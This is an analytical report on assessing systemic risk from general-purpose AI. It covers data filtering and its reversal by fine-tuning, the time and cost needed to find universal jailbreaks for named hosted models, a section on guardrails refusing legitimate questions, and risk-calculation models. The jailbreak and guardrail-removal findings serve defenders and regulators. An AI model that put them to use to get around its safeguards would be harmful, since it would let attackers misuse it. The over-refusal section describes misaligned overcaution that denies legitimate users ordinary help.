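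The effect of filtering the training data survived up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. It lasted more than ten times as long as the effect of the best methods applied after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those other methods, but the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. This matters because a hospital that trains a model on its own records could otherwise weaken the model's safeguards by accident.

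Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a training run of 10,000 steps costs only about $50. Good data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used text from a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests, even though it contained only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and get help from experts.

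The method has other known gaps:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance in a scientific paper. A second defence reduced this problem, but no defence in the study held when the researchers combined supplied information with further training. A person who can find the right paper may not need the model as much, though.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxic language. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate.
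- The models were much weaker than the leading ones, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions.

Hacking knowledge is particularly hard to filter out of training data, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro had only a modest effect. Partial filtering may not help in biology. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology collections when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the model's capabilities.

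### Work on filtering in 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for frontier models, although those are far larger than any in the study.

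A developer can also actively suppress the unwanted knowledge during the main training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this with medical knowledge in a one-billion-parameter model. To restore the knowledge, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

If the same factor applied to the models in *Deep Ignorance*, the $50 training run would cost $1,000, which a determined group could easily afford. But the run would need about 6 billion tokens of specialist text. O'Brien and colleagues' collection has about 150 million, which they used twice. An attacker would have to find much more text or repeat that collection 40 times, probably with diminishing returns. The shortage of text could therefore protect the model better than the price of computing does.

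Filtering training data fails as a safeguard when the removed data is public. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, removed virus proteins from the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting virus proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely intact. Further training on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost ability, for less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

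The downloadable version of the protein model ESM3 relies on this kind of data filtering. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, data filtering in such models slows or deters attackers but does not stop them outright. Undoing it has historically taken time and skill, and AI coding agents may reduce how much of each is needed.

### How hard it is to defeat the safeguards of hosted models

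A provider that keeps a model's weights private can use all four layers, and the best-defended systems have become much harder to jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse to the earlier system. They had to invent a new jailbreak for the later one, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

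AISI nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The answers it obtained, including those on one of the most heavily defended subjects, were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Davies reports that finding a jailbreak takes about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

As with prompt injection, a more capable model isn't automatically harder to attack. AISI attributes the differences between systems mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

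The seven hours an expert needs to jailbreak a hosted model offer some protection, because they give the provider time to notice a stream of suspicious requests and close the account. No provider monitors a person who works on a downloaded copy. Automation could weaken the protection for hosted models. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

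FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures models' resistance to jailbreaks by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal one. The non-profit ran the same automated attacks on four hosted models in July 2026. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

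| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the fields tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |

These costs assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. A skilled person could find many more jailbreaks in some of the models. Even the highest figures do not guarantee that a model will resist jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

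An attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. If all four models could do what he wants, his cost would be $58, no matter how much the makers of the other three spent on safeguards. If only the two best-defended models were capable enough, he would have to defeat the safeguards on one of them. Strong guardrails therefore matter most on models that are more capable than the rest.

AISI similarly argues that once a frontier model has a dangerous ability, building another model with the same ability becomes steadily cheaper, and someone will eventually release one with poor safeguards. Good safeguards on the leading models give defenders time to prepare, though they have only a few months in the case of hacking.

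### What "potential" asks of an assessor

An assessment of the potential for guardrail removal is more useful if it estimates how much money, skill and data the removal takes, and what the altered model could then do. Knowing only that removal is possible doesn't help distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, because it is possible for every open-weight model.

The cost of removing a model's guardrails matters only in relation to the harm that the altered model makes possible. For example, anyone might be able to remove one model's guardrails for $50, but that model provides no information about pathogens beyond what is in textbooks. Removing another model's guardrails might cost $1 million, after which it could guide a small team through an attack. The second model is probably more dangerous, because a single well-funded group could pay for the removal and carry out an attack.

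Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to assess the full range of versions that others might make from them. Auditors would need full access to the weights and would have to test many kinds of alteration, since a safeguard that withstands further training may fail when someone edits or compresses the model. Tse and colleagues report that current safeguards typically fail under at least some of these alterations.

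Few developers seem to test whether their safeguards withstand hostile training. In a review that mostly covers models from 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported results from such tests before release. They warn that without these tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in ordinary evaluations.

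The provider of a hosted model should ask the same questions, because anyone who steals the weights can remove the guardrails too. Filtering the training data would still offer some protection after a theft, but account checks would not.

The risk assessment can't be left to the person who removes the guardrails. That person normally won't count as a provider under the Commission's one-third test, and is unlikely to write an assessment if they are planning an attack.

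### When guardrails refuse legitimate work

Stronger guardrails can also block more legitimate questions. Suppose people ask a model a million biology questions every day, and 100 of those questions come from people who want to cause harm. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 95 harmful questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones. More than 99% of the blocked questions would come from students, doctors, researchers and others with good reasons to ask.

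Some users blocked by an overly strict filter would rephrase the question or give up. Others might switch to a model with weaker safeguards, or to an altered open model, where no provider could notice real misuse. The filter can therefore make it harder for the provider to monitor the subject it is worried about.

Providers can reduce this drawback by checking who their customers are, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5.2. This is harder when the training data has been filtered, because the model lacks the knowledge no matter who uses it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were about ten times less correct on common health questions. The experiment was designed to achieve this, but such a model would be useless to a doctor.

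Maiwald and colleagues describe a possible solution, in which the developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep the complete version for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could instead filter the training data and give trusted users a database of the removed material.

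AISI notes that models may be easier to safeguard on subjects with few legitimate uses. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask how to spread a pathogen, so a provider can refuse nearly every such request and turn away few legitimate users. But programmers ask models every day to look for security flaws, and a provider that refused all these requests would leave those flaws for attackers to find.

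## How the factors combine

How much a guardrail reduces risk depends on who uses the model and what else they can do. Most factors in Recital 110 interact in this way, but the lawmakers didn't say how to combine them.

Factors add if each contributes its own amount of risk regardless of the others. They multiply if each scales the effect of the others, so that doubling two of them quadruples the risk. A factor acts as a threshold if it makes no difference until it reaches a certain level. Factors that affect the same route to harm mostly multiply, the risks from separate routes add up, and a single missing ability can act as a threshold.

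### A simple calculation

For deliberate misuse, multiplying five terms gives a rough estimate of the harm in a year:

expected harm = users × attempts per user × share of attempts that get past guardrails × chance of success × harm per success

All the values below are invented.

| Term | Value | Factors that change it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | Reach, release strategy |
| Attempts per user | One per million | Conditions of misuse, autonomy |
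| Share that get past guardrails | 10% | Guardrail removal, release strategy |
| Chance of success after that | 1% | Capability, tools, autonomy, modalities |
| Harm per success | €100 million | Capability, tools |

These users make 100 attempts a year. Ten get past the guardrails, and each of those has a 1% chance of success, so one attempt succeeds every ten years on average. The expected harm is €10 million a year. Without guardrails, all 100 attempts go ahead, which raises the average to one success a year and the expected harm to €100 million a year. The chance of at least one success in a given year rises from about 10% to 63%.

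Suppose that new tools also raise the chance of success from 1% to 10%. With the guardrails in place, the tools alone would increase the expected successes from 0.1 to 1, as removing the guardrails alone did. Both changes together would increase them to 10, because the tools would help 100 attackers instead of 10. Adding the two separate increases to the original 0.1 would give only 1.9. A provider that assesses each change separately can therefore badly underestimate their combined effect.

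### Where the calculation misleads

The number of determined attackers hardly depends on how popular a model is. Suppose 20 criminal groups will find and use any model that suits them. Each makes one attempt a year, with an 80% chance of getting past the guardrails and, if it does, a 20% chance of succeeding. Together they add 3.2 expected successes a year to the 0.1 from ordinary users. If the model had 99% fewer users, leaving only 1 million, the total would fall from 3.3 to 3.2, or by about 3%.

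Multiplying averages also underestimates the number of successful attacks, because the people who can get past guardrails tend to be the ones who can carry out an attack. Of the 120 attempts in this example, about 22% get past the guardrails, and about 4% would succeed if there were no guardrails. Multiplying these two rates by 120 gives 1.1 expected successes, a third of the true figure.

Harm from ordinary use grows with the number of users. If 100 million people each ask 1,000 questions a year, and one answer in a billion leads to a serious injury, there will be 100 injuries a year. With 1 million users there would be one. Nobody in this example is trying to cause harm, so guardrails against misuse make no difference. An assessor has to calculate this harm separately and add it to the harm from attacks. Harm from correlated failure also has to be calculated separately, based on how many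 institutions would fail at once.

One missing ability can block an attack. Suppose an attack requires five steps, and a model gives the attacker a 50% chance at each of the first four but no chance at the fifth. If a better model raises the first four chances to 90%, the attack still has no chance of succeeding. If the next model also gives a 50% chance at the fifth step, the attack succeeds about 33% of the time (0.9^4 × 0.5). A regulator who counted only completed attacks would have had no warning of this increase, which is a good reason to measure progress on each step.

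The attacker may also have more than one way to complete the missing step. If either of two independent methods is enough, and each works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 51%. Testing only one method would underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

### Attack and defence

The simple calculation leaves out defenders, who can use the same capability to find and repair faults. A more capable model could therefore increase or reduce risk, depending on whether it helps attackers or defenders more.

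Suppose a program has 50 security flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. The chance that he finds at least one is over 99%. A better model doubles his chance for each flaw to 20%, but the defenders have the model too. If they use it to fix 45 flaws first, his chance of finding at least one of the remaining five is 67%, so the model has made the program safer. If they fix only 25, his chance is still over 99%, so the repairs barely help. The attacker needs just one flaw, so defenders benefit only if they fix nearly all of them.

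Risk also depends on how fast attackers move relative to defenders. Suppose criminals take 30 days to turn a published fix into an attack, and hospitals take 20 days to install the fix, so the hospitals are protected in time. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day and the hospitals' time to ten, every hospital is exposed for nine days. If hospitals later learn to install fixes within a day, the danger disappears. The same capability can therefore raise risk for a few years and then reduce it.

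Repairing flaws currently seems to lag behind finding and exploiting them. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News, in *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), that detection has become dramatically better but correction hasn't sped up equally. His colleague Justin Cappos says in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) that AI is not quite as good at creating patches as it is at exploiting flaws. These are two experts' opinions, but they fit Anthropic's experience that fixing flaws has become the bottleneck. Defenders may be worse off in biology, since vaccines take longer than patches.

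### The outages of November 2026

Hurried repairs can also do damage. A series of outages hit American companies and government agencies within a week in November 2026. The table combines accounts from Grantham-Philips and colleagues and from ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026).

| Date | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and workplace tools, worldwide | In part, a hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
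| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which grounded all US flights for more than four hours | New cables let through more data than an older system could handle |
| 16 November | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase, with delays at other banks | A software bug |
| 16 November | Applications used by United Airlines pilots | A "technology issue" |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
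| 17 November | Sign-ins at Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance |

Officials have linked only the NSA outage to flaws that AI helped find. These flaws were in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and authorities issued an urgent alert about them in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, did "not come back up" after patching. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*). The PHP repairs also caused limited outages and delays elsewhere, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues.

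At a congressional hearing on 18 November, Clayton said the outages were separate and not a coordinated attack, and the FBI's deputy director said there was no sign of malicious activity in any of them. Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, notes that earlier explanations had varied. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, had said on television that AI may have been responsible, but he gave a different account at the hearing. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its own outage.

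Clayton also told Congress that organisations are patching and upgrading their systems more often, partly because computing and applications have advanced. More frequent patching could explain a general rise in outages, but it doesn't show that AI caused any particular one. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained to ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages. To determine whether AI contributed to an outage, investigators would need to know which flaw the organisation was repairing, who or what had found the flaw, and whether the organisation had shortened its usual testing.

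More patching can lead to more outages, even if each patch is as safe as before. If one patch in 1,000 takes a system down, an organisation that installs 50 a year has about a 5% chance of at least one outage. At 500 a year, the chance is 39%. These outages are a harm caused by defence, but leaving the flaws open might still be worse, so the defenders may have been right to hurry.

The NSA case doesn't fit the simple calculation. It involved no attacker and no failed guardrail, and the AI had apparently done what defenders wanted. Its capability still contributed to an outage, because the AI found flaws faster than people could safely repair them.

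### Literature reviews and expert surveys

The factors in Recital 110 are plausible, but the research that lists and ranks sources of risk mostly records expert opinion. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 documents, selected from 1,781 found in three academic databases. It identified 50 sources of risk and 13 categories of systemic risk, such as control, democracy, discrimination, security and warfare.

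Some of the 50 sources correspond to factors in the recital, including the ability to enhance pathogens, high levels of decision-making autonomy, and the dominance of a few models, which the review calls "algorithmic monoculture". Others arise outside any single model, such as competition between countries, advertising-driven business and slow regulation. No entry mentions tool access, release strategy, new modalities or the removal of guardrails, although the list includes terrorist access to AI and models' vulnerability to manipulated inputs.

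The review can't confirm the lawmakers' list because Uuk and colleagues describe how the literature characterises risks without judging whether they are plausible. They also used the AI Act's definition and examples to choose search terms and sort their findings, which made some agreement with the Act inevitable. This first version of the review is based on a rapid reading, and a significant share of the documents had no peer review. Its most useful conclusion here is that systemic risks seldom have a single source and usually build up gradually, which is a problem for assessments that consider one factor at a time.

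In a separate survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), 76 experts rated 27 ways of reducing risk. They considered four kinds of harm: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Each range below runs from the kind of harm with the least agreement to the one with the most.

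| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Limits on risk, set by a third party, that halt development or release | 51–78% |

The wide range for filtering suggests that experts don't expect one safeguard to work equally well against every harm. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible, but the survey assumed that the law would require the measures, companies would implement them well and competent regulators would oversee them. Only about 8% of the experts worked in industry, where they might have seen how such measures fail. The percentages measure agreement among the experts, so a provider can't use them to estimate how much an audit would reduce the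 risk.

A larger and newer survey has a related weakness. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how severe various risks would be if companies and governments took no further measures. They rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe. But an AI that helps make a biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and experts who gave the same rating may have imagined different routes to the harm.

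### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

Quantitative risk modelling makes those routes explicit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states sabotaging infrastructure. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. This is close to the simple calculation above, but it counts attackers directly, which avoids the mistake of assuming that the number of determined attackers depends on the number of users.

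They divided each attack into steps, all of which must succeed. They first estimated the risk without useful AI, and then how much each term would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Because every estimate is a range, they repeatedly drew values from the ranges and looked at the spread of the results.

The estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of late 2025. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the estimators thought AI tools of the time might hinder or mislead skilled attackers. The fall may also be an artefact, because the estimators' ranges were much narrower than those in the original data, which lowered the averages. The estimates were considerably higher for a model that could solve all the benchmark tasks than for the AI of 2025.

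None of the four terms was the main cause of the increase in risk across all scenarios. When terms multiply, logarithms give each term's share of an increase. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and makes success four times as likely, the risk is eight times as large. That is three doublings, one from the number of attackers and two from the success rate, so the number of attackers accounts for one third of the increase and the success rate for two thirds.

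Much of the input is judgement:

| Input | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| What AI models can do | Measured on two benchmarks of hacking tasks |
| Past attacks, success rates and losses | Incomplete records, with one expert reviewing each scenario |
| How much AI helps ransomware attacks on small companies | Estimates by nine experts |
| How much AI helps in the other eight scenarios | Estimates by Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five experts, checked by one person |
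| Guardrails | Left out, on the assumption that attackers have full access |
| Defenders' response | Left out, because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster |

The least certain step is from a benchmark score to real damage, because no objective data link the two. In the ransomware scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

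Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They consider the numbers more useful for helping experts find out exactly where they disagree. To account for guardrails, they suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This probability is the 10% in the simple calculation. Leaving it out is the same as setting it to 100%, which is reasonable for an open-weight model but too pessimistic for a well-defended hosted one.

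Evidence can replace some of the expert judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start with an expert's estimate and adjust it as results come in. For example, experts might put an attack's chance of success at 1%, with about as much confidence as if they had seen one success in 100 attempts. If evaluators then make 100 attempts and succeed seven times, the combined total is eight successes in 200, so the new estimate is 4%. If the experts had been less confident, the same test would have moved the estimate closer to 7%.

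### Scoring factors or modelling scenarios

An assessor can score each factor separately or work through whole scenarios. Annex XIII suits separate scoring because it lists criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. The Code of Practice requires signatories to write scenarios for each risk they identify.

Scores are cheap and make it easy to compare models, but adding them up can be misleading. Suppose an assessor rates two models from 0 to 10:

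| | Model A, downloadable | Model B, a popular chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 9 | 6 |
| Ease of removing guardrails | 9 | 3 |
| Reach | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 19 |

The totals are equal, but the dangers are very different. Model A is the greater concern if a well-organised group is planning an attack, because the group needs only one copy, while Model B is the greater concern if everyday answers contain a subtle bias. No single formula works for both scenarios. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them, for example, gives 81 for Model A and 180 for Model B, which would rank Model B as more dangerous even for the attack.

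Separate scores can also count the same thing several times. Annex XIII lists parameters, data and training compute, but compute is roughly six times the product of the other two, so scoring all three would count a large model's size three times. Some sources of risk also involve more than one AI system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Code's sources of risk include collusion and failed coordination with other AI systems, which a score for a single model could easily miss.

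Scenarios avoid these problems but take far more work. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, and only nine of the 43 experts Murray's team approached took part. Assessors can also model only the attacks they think of, so they may miss a new kind of attack or a chain of events like the one at the NSA.

Providers also get little help with presenting the results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that the Code gives high-level examples of risk estimates but no specific guidance on showing uncertainty or several possible routes to harm. The paper also warns against settling on a simplified score too early. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that the Code requires measurable risk tiers but gives too little practical guidance on turning them into a working system.

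Expected harm is one possible common measure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing misuse limits on it, with estimates that depend on both the model's capabilities and how the provider releases it. A regulator could then compare a capable hosted model with a weaker open one. But the worst case can be much worse than the average, as with the thousand hospitals that share one model, so an assessor should also report the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount, even if experts find such extremes hard to estimate.

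The two approaches suit different decisions. The Commission has to decide quickly which models deserve attention, often without access to them, and Annex XIII lists facts it can collect. It would do better to look closer at any model with a very high value on one criterion than to rely on a total score. A provider that knows its own model, safeguards and customers can develop scenarios for the most serious risks, using the factors in Recital 110 as a checklist for each one.

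Scenarios are most useful when a provider is about to change something. Suppose the provider in the first example is considering publishing its model's weights and works through the scenario while it can still keep them private. The model's capability score would stay the same, but the share of attempts that get past the guardrails would rise from 10% to nearly 100%. That would raise the expected number of successful attacks from 0.1 to about 1 a year, before counting any new users.
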